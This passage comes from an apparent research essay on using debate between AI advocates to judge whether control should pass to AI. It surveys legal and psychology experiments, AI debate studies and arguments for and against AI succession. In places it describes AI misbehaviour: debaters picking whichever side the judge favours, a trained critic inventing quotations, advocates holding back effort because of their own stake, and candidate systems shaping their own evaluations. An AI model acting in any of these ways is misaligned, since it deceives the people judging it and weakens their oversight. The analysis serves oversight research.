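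Partisans in the experiment searched harder than neutral attorneys, as defenders of the adversary system had claimed, but only when most of the facts were against them. With 25 per cent of the facts in their favour, partisans bought about 26 facts on average and neutral attorneys about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Two opposed partisans together also gave the court no more separate facts than two neutral attorneys did, and every arrangement delivered between 18 and about 20.

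Partisan and neutral attorneys gave the court different mixtures of facts. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, whereas neutral attorneys passed on roughly what they had found. Lind and colleagues worked out what a judge would have heard from each pairing.

| Pairing | Evidence found | Evidence presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral attorneys | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
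| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | about 60–40 in favour of the partisan |

Two partisan advocates made a lopsided case look closer than it was, because the one on the losing side looked for more evidence. Lind and colleagues see a benefit in this if the early evidence is unrepresentative, since the extra search corrects for that. But it makes the case look misleadingly even to the judge if the early evidence was representative. A debate on AI succession could therefore seem balanced even if nearly all the good evidence were on one side.

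For AI advocates, the more worrying pairing is a partisan with a neutral attorney. The system arguing for a transfer might fight to win while its opponent, because of habits from training or a lack of enthusiasm for its side, fairly reports whatever it finds. The organisers would wrongly believe they had two partisans. Judging by these students, evenly balanced evidence could reach the judges as 60–40, and the losing advocate might look admirably honest in the transcript.

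Few people have repeated such comparisons. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) could name only four experimental works that compared adversarial with inquisitorial procedure, in which the court does the investigating. The four, which include the 1972 study and one by Michael Block and colleagues from 2000, all concern how well each system brings out facts and reaches accurate decisions. In a related paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) study how decision-makers behave when the decisive facts never come out, as would often happen in a debate on succession. They test a hypothesis from the economist Hyun Song Shin that the two systems differ predictably in how they treat such silence.

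Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, conclude that neither an adversarial nor an inquisitorial system is always better. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. If five reports on AI judges scored +8, −2, −2, −2 and −6, where a positive score favours a transfer, the adversarial court would compare +8 with −6 and lean towards the transfer. A neutral investigator who read all five would find an average of −0.8 and lean slightly against it. But a neutral investigator may know far less than the parties about where to find the reports.

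### Rules that courts add to rivalry

Courts supervise the contest between the two lawyers. The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman treats the right to counsel, the right to confront hostile witnesses and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt as parts of the adversary system. He sees protecting individual rights in a free society as an essential function of that system. This part of the defence does not apply to the succession debate, because an AI advocate there has no client facing prison. The rules for that debate are justified only if they help the judges reach a good decision.

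In many courts, each side must show the other relevant documents before the trial. AI advocates could meet a stricter version of this rule than human lawyers do. The organisers could log all of each system's searches and give both advocates equal access to the logs. Such a rule would have stopped the partisans in the 1973 experiment from withholding most of what they found. It would conflict with giving the advocates separate sources, unless the organisers opened the logs only after the searches had finished. Disclosure also cannot cover what a model learned in training, since neither side has a list of it.

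Duties of candour are harder to transfer to AI advocates. A lawyer may argue for a conclusion they doubt, but may not knowingly tell the court something false or offer fabricated evidence. Software can check an AI advocate's quotations and figures against their sources, but proving that the advocate *knew* a statement was false requires measuring what it believes, and the available measures are crude. A lawyer who breaks these duties can also lose their licence. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a rule that proven fabrication loses the debate, applied in training as well as in the final contest. Such a rule seems necessary because the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained at DeepMind invented quotations when its judge was too weak to notice.

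Cross-examination is easier to arrange for AI advocates than for human witnesses, since an opponent can question a copy. But Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* finds that it makes a court's decisions worse without suitable safeguards. Two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to show the court, and a cross-examiner then tries to convince the court that the other side has held something back. An AI advocate skilled at arousing suspicion could convince judges of this even when its opponent had hidden nothing. Logs of each side's searches would help here too, because the judges could check whether anything was missing.

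The burden of proof does not depend on the advocates' cooperation. It determines what the judges should do if they remain unsure, and the organisers can set it in advance. Damaska's distinction between reducing wrongful convictions and reducing errors of every kind applies here. A heavy burden on the advocate for a transfer would prevent some wrongful transfers and cause some wrongful refusals. It may not reduce the total number of mistakes, though people could at least reconsider a refusal.

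Courts often fail to give opposing parties equal resources. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that each party's wealth limits its investigation, which can produce large inequalities. The organisers of an AI debate could give both advocates the same computing budget. Giving them the same ability would be harder, and an equal budget does not help if one advocate chooses not to use its share.

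### Whether it matters that the advocate believes it

For centuries the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints, and many organisations now ask a member to oppose the majority for the sake of discussion. Research on small groups suggests that people respond differently to someone who sincerely disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others agreed with them that it should be low. In some groups, another member argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had programmed the arguments to be word for word the same. Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts,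 and the researchers counted the total and how many were the participant's own rather than paraphrases of what others had said.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed up an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to bolster their initial view. Participants there did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, which might have explained the result. In the new experiment, some groups therefore knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know. The experiment also measured the number and quality of people's solutions, and sincere dissent did better than devil's advocacy. Varol (2018) summarises the research by saying that groups with an appointed devil's advocate think with little more originality than groups with no dissenter.

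The psychologist Charlan Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that someone who really disagrees with you makes you think, whereas you can't properly argue with a person who is only pretending. She also says that an honest dissenter helps even when wrong, because any break in a unanimous majority frees other people to speak.

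Judges in a debate on succession would know that both advocates had been given their sides. If Nemeth and colleagues' result carries over, the judges may engage less with the arguments than they would if they thought the speakers were sincere. But the experiments differed from such a debate in ways that could matter. The participants belonged to a group that had nearly made up its mind, and only one person was playing a role. The debate would be more like a trial, where everyone knows that both lawyers are doing a job and nobody expects to change a lawyer's mind.

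Lawyers may not stay detached for long either. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of legal combat, argues that playing a partisan role distorts how people interpret evidence and shifts their own view of a case towards the side they are on. A human advocate who began by acting might therefore end up sincere, which could make them more convincing but a worse source of advice about which objections are serious.

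### AI debaters and their own opinions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system argues better for something it already believes. Earlier debate experiments had used questions with known answers and counted defending a wrong answer as lying. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who believes a false answer is not lying, and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth.

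Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty were questions of opinion, including whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They put each question to each model five times, took the most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the question. They kept only the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. This consistency is evidence of a stable response, and they call it a relatively weak way to measure belief.

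Every model then debated every other. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, chose the winner. In simultaneous debates, the debaters wrote each round's arguments without seeing each other's, and each model argued both sides of every question. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read what the first had just written. The experiment also included consultancy.

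Before the sequential debates and the consultancies, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's beliefs, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would favor. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own view. Advocates that choose freely may therefore pick the side their audience already favors, regardless of which side is right. If most of the judges opposed succession, both AI systems might choose to oppose it, which is a reason to assign the sides.

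All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The effect appeared in both kinds of debate and in consultancy, but its size varied between models. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when each argued for its own belief, but Claude's persuasiveness fell more when it had to argue against its belief.

The design makes it difficult to say how much of this effect comes from belief. Another question was whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. Presumably nearly every model says no, so the debater arguing against the bribe is arguing for its own belief. It will usually win, but it would probably win even without any beliefs, because it has the better side. Haiku may well have shared the debaters' opinion. It picked the same answer in about 85 per cent of the debates on any given question, no matter which model argued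 for it. Carro and colleagues accept that Haiku's own views played a substantial part. A cleaner test would use questions on which the models disagree and compare a believer with a non-believer arguing the same side.

However, Carro and colleagues also gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and may lead to more elaborate accounts, as it does in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. Alternatively, the unpopular side may need more explanation, since people rarely ask for evidence for a widely shared view, such as that bribery is wrong. In either case, a human judge should not take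 a clear, well-supported argument as a sign that the advocate believes it.

Speaking second also helped. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, with each model opening once on each of 145 questions, so the second speaker would have won about 145 debates if order had no effect. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack, and nobody can answer its last argument. Organisers can avoid this by having both sides submit each round at the same time. If they have the sides take turns anyway, for the reasons that Beniers and colleagues give, the advocate against a transfer would naturally speak second and have this advantage. The organisers might welcome that when the transfer is irreversible, but they should choose it deliberately and tell the judges.

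The models also differed in skill. In simultaneous debates, o3 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in 61 per cent of contests, GPT-4o in 69 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80 per cent. All four were commercial models available in the same year, and they had the same word limit. Assigning each side of a debate on succession to a different company's best model could therefore give one side a considerable advantage.

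### If every model leans the same way

Organisers can correct for unequal skill by holding the debate twice and swapping the sides. Suppose model A beats model B 70 per cent of the time when neither side of the question has an advantage. If A argues for a transfer in one debate and against it in the other, the case for a transfer wins 70 per cent of the time in the first and 30 per cent in the second. The average is 50 per cent, so the difference in skill cancels out.

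Now suppose both models believe that AI systems should take over, and that arguing for a held belief raises the odds of winning by half. (This figure is illustrative, as Carro and colleagues don't give one.) The case for a transfer then wins about 78 per cent of the time when A argues it and 39 per cent when B does, for an average of about 58 per cent. Swapping sides cancels the advantage of skill but not the advantage of belief, because whichever model argues against a transfer is arguing against its own opinion. Assigning sides by lot has the same limitation. If the models leaned against succession instead, the case for a transfer would be at an equal disadvantage.

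If the models disagreed about succession, organisers could give each side to a model that believed it. This might make the contest fairer and the advocates more like Nemeth's sincere dissenters. Finding out whether current models disagree requires testing their preferences, and even a belief that a model states consistently may not drive its behaviour as an advocate.

The judges also affect how much a belief shared by the advocates would distort the verdict. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judge was another language model, which may have shared the debaters' views. Human judges might not share them, and a judge's strong opposition to succession could easily outweigh a modest loss of persuasiveness in the advocate arguing against it. A shared belief could do more harm by narrowing the advocates' search for arguments, because judges cannot compensate for objections they never hear.

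A preference about the outcome differs from a belief, and Dewatripont and Tirole's model can show how it would affect an advocate's effort. In the earlier example, each advocate cared only about the bonus, and 4.2 units were enough to make either of them search. Suppose instead that both would also gain 2 units if the assembly approved a transfer. The advocate for a transfer then needs a bonus of only about 2.2 units, because it wants that result anyway. The advocate for removing AI from the courts needs 5.5 units, about two and a half times as much, because searching lowers the chance of the transfer it wants from 40 to 24 per cent.

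If the assembly paid both advocates the original 4.2 units, only one of them would search seriously, even though the rules would look equal. Lawyers face a milder version of this conflict when both sides profit from a long case.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a decision-maker advised by two perfectly informed experts who care about the outcome and have no assigned side. When both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker never benefits from consulting both. Assigning each expert a side can help if the reward for winning outweighs the expert's own preference. But the organisers would have to set that reward without knowing the strength of the preference, and an advocate that wanted the transfer would have no reason to reveal how strongly it did.

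## Turning succession into questions that can be argued

Nobody knows the correct answer to "Should AI succeed humanity?", but the question contains many smaller ones, and people can check the answers to some of those. The writings of supporters and opponents of succession are a useful place to start looking for them.

### The case for succession

The most carefully reasoned case is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, an article in *Bioethics*. Shiller assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, and that they will find it comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing. His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with a comparatively small sacrifice, they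 should do so, even if this changes who will exist.

Shiller defends this principle by appealing to a widely accepted one, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Large policies affect who meets and has children, so if a country burns coal for another fifty years, most of the people living in the hotter world of 2200 will owe their existence to that choice. They can't complain that the coal made them worse off, yet most of us think burning it would be wrong. Shiller reasons that if it is wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, we should expect an equal reason to choose more over less. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than ours. He concludes that people should let humanity end and leave the resources to its successors.

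He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would dwindle over generations as people had artificial children instead of natural ones, and a token number of humans could remain in small communities. He says this would be "the good and decent thing" to do but stops short of calling it a duty, and people who declined might have done nothing wrong.

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected humans to keep more than that. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a "long, comfortable retirement" in which people live on taxes from fully automated companies and robots cannot vote. Anyone who wants to become a machine must give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space. Humans keep Earth, while the former humans and the companies that have lost their parent firms, which he calls Exes, redesign themselves without limit in space and get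 almost everything else.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He told Patel that the result could still be good or bad, but he is less guarded elsewhere. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good", and in *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, he recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The four steps don't support either remark, though his low opinion of humanity's record, which he also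 mentioned to Patel, supports them a little.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, offers a standard for when replacement would be good. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" makes moral value a consequence of the other three. Shapiro, who once shared this outlook, summarises Faggella's position in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) as a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. The astronomer Martin Rees makes stepping aside conditional on the successors being conscious. According to Faggella, in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Rees thinks that losing our species would be less of a tragedy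 than wasting the chance to seed a far more diverse future.

### The case against, and the case for delay

Some opponents would refuse even a successor that was better by every objective measure. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which "our actual descendants" spread over the planets, even if this happens more slowly and with less total well-being. Its author doesn't object to chimps evolving into humans, but thinks it would be a different kind of process if llamas that chimps raised for meat became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. But this example combines two possible objections, that the llamas belong to another lineage and that the chimps presumably never agreed to be sterilised.

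Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives a reason why lineage might count. It holds that value is always value to someone, and that no universal viewpoint exists from which to assign it. On this view, people who want a human future don't have to show that the universe would be better for it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value, and they consider a successor only if humanity is going extinct anyway. *Why I am not a successionist* makes the same exception. Both positions therefore depend partly on a forecast of whether humanity will survive, since someone who came to think extinction nearly certain would have to ask which successor to build.

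Whether humans consent to succession is a separate question. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans, would side with humanity. The aliens might have richer lives than ours, but they would violate people's rights to life, liberty and property. Shiller and Sutton can accept this argument, because Shiller excludes force and Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary.

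Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main routes to succession are force and trickery. Teslo adds that even optimistic visions of succession leave little room for human self-determination. A peaceful vote would not mean that everyone had consented, because a permanent transfer binds the people who voted no and everyone born afterwards.

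Others object that nobody knows enough yet. Alexander would want a successor to be conscious, to consist of distinct individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy, and he doubts that such systems will appear by default. Consciousness might accompany only a small part of the information processing that makes a system useful. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* argues that a posthuman's own report that it is happy would not be trustworthy, so asking the successors would not settle the matter. Kulveit warns that people understand consciousness, meaning and value so poorly that replacing humanity could destroy things they have not yet learned to recognise, perhaps irreversibly. These are reasons to wait, and unlike the argument from lineage, they would lose their force if understanding improved.

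### Facts, forecasts and values

These claims differ in what an opponent could do with them in front of a judge.

| Claim | Kind | What an opponent could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Most people want their own children to inherit the future | Factual | Surveys |
| Artificial minds can be conscious | Factual | Rival theories, but no agreed test |
| Builders can easily leave out human failings | Predictive | Records of how existing systems behave |
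| The most intelligent agents end up with the most power | Predictive | Historical exceptions, and institutions that might prevent it |
| Moral value follows from capability | Evaluative | Cases in which the judge already thinks otherwise |
| Human descendants matter more than happier machines | Evaluative | Other opinions of the judge that conflict with it |

Factual claims can be harder to refute than other claims. Whether a given machine is conscious is a question of fact, but an advocate could probably argue more effectively against a forecast about political institutions. Shiller calls doubt about artificial minds very reasonable but "precarious" for a firm opponent of his conclusion. If science removed the doubt, the opponent would have no moral argument left.

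An advocate can't conclusively refute a forecast during a debate, but can weaken it with past cases. For example, some people hope that humans will keep up with AI by merging with it. Alexander replies that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but that the human now adds nothing. An opponent might answer that governing differs from chess because people have to accept the result. The judge would then have a narrower question to decide and some evidence on it.

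Gaps in reasoning are the easiest errors to expose, because a judge needs no expertise to see them. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but was not persuaded to welcome the result. He said that someone in tsarist Russia who thought things were going badly should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. When Sutton suggested that people might choose to regard AI systems as their offspring, Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so kinship with the next rulers does not make them safe.

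Explanations of why people believe something deserve less weight. Kulveit thinks successionist ideas spread because AI progress is painful to think about, and it hurts less to see replacement as heroic or inevitable. That may well be true, but people can also adopt correct ideas because they bring relief. An advocate who relied on this explanation would invite the judge to skip Shiller's premises.

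Advocates can argue about evaluative claims up to a point. An advocate arguing against Faggella could describe a machine that outperforms humanity at everything, feels nothing and fills the galaxy with paperclips. A judge who sees no moral value in that machine has to give up the idea that value follows from capability. Shiller's argument is harder to rebut because he ties his premise to a common belief about harming future generations, but he accepts that readers may treat the argument as a refutation of its own assumptions. It shows that a judge can't keep all the premises and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't determine which the judge should give up. Someone who is more confident that human extinction would be wrong than that the Future Beneficence Principle is right can reject the principle without making an error that an advocate could point to.

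### What waiting is worth

The case for delay is easier to assess with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose an assembly can permanently transfer control to a particular group of AI systems, which have a 60 per cent chance of being good successors and a 40 per cent chance of being bad ones. The assembly values a good succession at +100, a bad one at −200, and continued human control at 0. Transferring control now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so if the only alternative is never to transfer it, the assembly should keep human control.

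Now suppose that the assembly can first hold an inquiry, which subtracts 5 from the expected value and identifies the kind of successor with 90 per cent accuracy. The assembly transfers control only if the inquiry finds that the systems are good. It would approve good successors in 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, of cases, which adds 54, and mistakenly approve bad ones in 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent, which subtracts 8. Waiting is therefore worth 54 − 8 − 5, or 41. Of every 58 transfers, 4 would still go to bad successors, so people who refuse to gamble on anything permanent could reject the calculation.

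| Assumptions | Transfer now | Wait, then decide | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −20 | 41 | 0 |
| Good successors are 70 per cent likely | 10 | 52 | 0 |
| Bad successors cost 100 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| Waiting costs 30 | −20 | 16 | 0 |
| Inquiry is 60 per cent accurate | −20 | −1 | 0 |
| Inquiry passes 90 per cent of good and 50 per cent of bad successors | −20 | 9 | 0 |
| Inquiry passes 90 per cent of both | −20 | −23 | 0 |

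Advocates debating "now or never" would argue most over the 60 per cent probability, because the right answer changes from "never" to "now" once it passes two thirds. With the inquiry available, that dispute hardly matters, because waiting is the best choice at any probability between about 23 and 92 per cent. The advocates would also dispute how bad a bad successor would be, which is partly a question of values. The advocate for a transfer might say that the loss from delay is far greater than 5, for instance because better government would save lives in the meantime. That loss would have to exceed 46 before "never" became the better choice.

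Both advocates might leave the 90 per cent figure unchallenged. It depends on who runs the inquiry, who designs the tests and who interprets the results, and by then perhaps only AI systems will be able to do this work. If they favoured a transfer, or if the candidates helped to write their own tests, bad successors would pass more often. If 50 per cent of bad successors pass, waiting is worth 9. If bad successors pass as often as good ones, waiting is worth −23, slightly less than transferring control at once, because the assembly has waited for an inquiry and learned nothing from it. Yet the advocates for succession and delay could both recommend an inquiry run by AI systems, and the assembly would think it had chosen the cautious option. Organisers could prevent this by including the choice of investigators in the question, so that somebody has to argue about it.

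Both sides might also find it convenient to assume that successors are simply good or bad. Forethought's *Better Futures* treats the value of the future as a matter of degree. In one set of its figures, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but a surviving future is only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Making survival certain would then gain 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while making a surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent. In the assembly's case, suppose half of the good successors are worth only +10. The value of waiting drops from 41 to about 17, and an inquiry that looks only for disasters won't distinguish these successors from the better ones. The figures in *Better Futures* also cast doubt on the 0 for human control, since a future run by humans could turn out much better or worse than the present.

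### Now, later, never or in part

A two-sided debate can't easily represent these options. Suppose that of 100 jurors, 30 want to transfer control now, 35 want to decide after an inquiry and might then agree, and 35 oppose ever transferring it. If the organisers ask "Should humanity transfer control to AI now?", the jury votes no by 70 to 30. If they ask "Should humanity be willing to transfer control to AI one day?", the same jury votes yes by 65 to 35. Newspapers could truthfully report either that the public had rejected succession or that it had accepted it.

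The wording also determines what each advocate has to prove. An advocate opposing a transfer now needs to show only that people don't yet know enough. If the question is whether a transfer should ever happen, the same advocate must show that no future evidence could justify it, which even many critics of succession don't believe. An advocate who was right to counsel delay could therefore lose the debate over whether a transfer should ever happen.

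"In part" covers an even wider range, from one court to everything beyond the Earth, as in Moravec's scheme. *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) lists five visions of handing over control, with labels that include "Night Watchman", "President Claude" and "God". If the question is only whether to "hand control to AI", its advocate can defend the "Night Watchman" version and obtain a mandate that also covers "God".

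A partial transfer can be worthwhile for the information it provides. Suppose the assembly hands over a tenth of the powers during the inquiry. By the earlier figures, this lowers the plan's value by 2 on average. If watching the systems at work raises the inquiry's accuracy to 95 per cent, the whole plan is worth 57 − 4 − 5 − 2 = 46, compared with 41 for waiting alone. This holds only if people can take the powers back, because otherwise the trial is already part of a permanent transfer.

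Organisers can also cause trouble by combining two questions in one. The proposition for one published debate, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, was that society should support AI "for enhancing humanity and even generating a posthuman species". A listener who wants better medicine but no new species would misreport their view by voting either way. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, identifies a related confusion. Some people want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds, but strongly object to being displaced by separately built AI systems. Torres expects biological humans to die out either way, because posthumans would have no use for them. A debate could test that forecast only if its question kept the two futures separate.

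Single words in a question can matter as much. In a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University, Moravec called robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children does. Sutton thinks that whether to call AI systems our offspring is "our choice". Using the phrase "our artificial descendants" in the question would settle the argument from lineage for the judges before the debate began.

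Both advocates should therefore approve the wording, and so should people with no tie to either, in case the same phrase suits both sides. Judges could also rank the options. In the jury above, if supporters of "now" and supporters of "never" both rank waiting second, waiting beats "now" by 70 to 30 and "never" by 65 to 35. But middle options tend to do well in rankings, and this one depends on an inquiry that the advocates may not have examined.

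### What a correct verdict could mean

One could object that verdicts about values can't be correct, however well the question is worded. If there are no facts about what is good, the judges' decision might show only which advocate was more persuasive. Sutton asked Patel whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from raising their children to be honest.

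Part of the objection fails whatever one thinks about values, because a verdict can be wrong by the judges' own standards. Judges who share Rees's view might approve a transfer because they believe the successors are conscious. If the successors feel nothing, the judges have made a mistake that they would acknowledge. Debate could help prevent such mistakes without settling the nature of value.

For the remaining disagreement, a correct verdict could mean the one that the judges would endorse if they knew the relevant facts, had heard the best arguments and had taken time to think. Organisers could look for signs of this by recalling the judges after a year, or by presenting the question to several panels with different advocates. If the verdict kept changing, it probably never reflected a considered view. A stable verdict would be weaker evidence that it did, since skilled advocates might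 have permanently changed the judges' values in ways the judges would have resented had they known in advance. Organisers could partly guard against this by asking the judges beforehand which kinds of persuasion they would accept.

Reflection might also lead people to different conclusions. A judge who cares most about well-being could agree with Shiller, and one who cares most about lineage could reject him, without either having overlooked anything. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* is more pessimistic and holds that people cannot make moral judgements about inhuman futures at all. If so, supporters of succession could not claim that such a future would be better, but opponents could not call it worse either, so the essay also appeals to the innate moral value of humanity.

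The procedure could instead only map the disagreement. At the end, the judges would publish the facts that both advocates accept, the forecasts on which they differ and by how much, and the value judgements on which the answer then depends. For example, they might report that no judge would approve a transfer to unconscious systems, but that the panel would split over lineage if the systems were conscious. The assembly would still have to vote, but its members would know which disagreements their decision depended on.

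A map is more modest than a verdict, and probably more reliable where values conflict. It complicates the contest, though, because advocates trained to win still need a criterion for winning. The judges could score them on each factual claim and forecast and leave the values unscored. They could not score a claim that neither advocate raised, and a question that neither raised, such as who should run the inquiry, would also be missing from the map.

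## How well human judges decide after hearing both sides

Judges have to work out which of two capable advocates to believe about things they can't check themselves. The newest evidence comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

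The judges were 507 people recruited online, and each saw only one exchange. Beforehand, they answered a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They also chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the exchange, they chose again. Asking first let the researchers separate what judges learned from what they already knew. About half began with the wrong answer to the general question.

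Ninety-two judges answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered again. Thirty-eight were right before the debate (41.3 per cent) and 53 were right afterwards (57.6 per cent). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Forty-one of them were right before and 39 after, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

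The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the judges still didn't do very well. They got 53 out of 92 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but that final gap could easily arise by chance between groups this small. Judges who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent, so more than half still chose the false statement after hearing a capable model defend the true one.

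In another version, judges read the debate about policy in the 1970s and then answered a different question, whether a crash in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which is again close enough to half that it could be chance. An assembly that learned something from a debate about AI in the courts could not count on its members applying it to AI in the army.

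### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about it were true. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, citing sources, and the judges could question them between rounds. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

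| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 per cent | 63.4 → 55.9 per cent |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 per cent | 59.3 → 64.3 per cent |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 per cent | 61.4 → 60.0 per cent |

The two groups started at about the same level because a general outlook doesn't settle many specific claims. Someone who trusts masks may still misjudge a claim that home-made ones block less than surgical ones. Sceptics gained as much from debate as everyone else. But they also gained five points from the consultant, so the advantage of debate over consultancy is not statistically significant for them. (The team tried climate claims too, but only with AI judges.)

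A single consultant did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. This happened in 140 sessions, and the judge kept the right answer in just under half of them. Mainstream judges kept it about 40 per cent of the time. If humanity asked one AI system about succession and the system was wrong, people who had started with the right view might abandon it.

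Debate protected correct beliefs better than it corrected firm mistakes. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70 per cent confident, a debate changed the answer a third of the time and a consultant did so 42 per cent of the time, though that difference could be due to chance. Debate may do less to correct firm mistakes because it always supplies an advocate for what the judge already thinks. Many people judging AI succession would arrive with firm opinions, and the evidence for debate is weakest for this group.

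Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' confidence with their results using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their stated confidence was slightly better than no information after debate and misleading after consultancy.

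### When the judge is another AI

People would make the final decision on succession, but they might first use AI judges to sort through thousands of factual claims. The experiments offer little support for this. When Carro and colleagues gave the science debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it. Those judges may just have been following their instructions, which told them to keep to an assigned outlook but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

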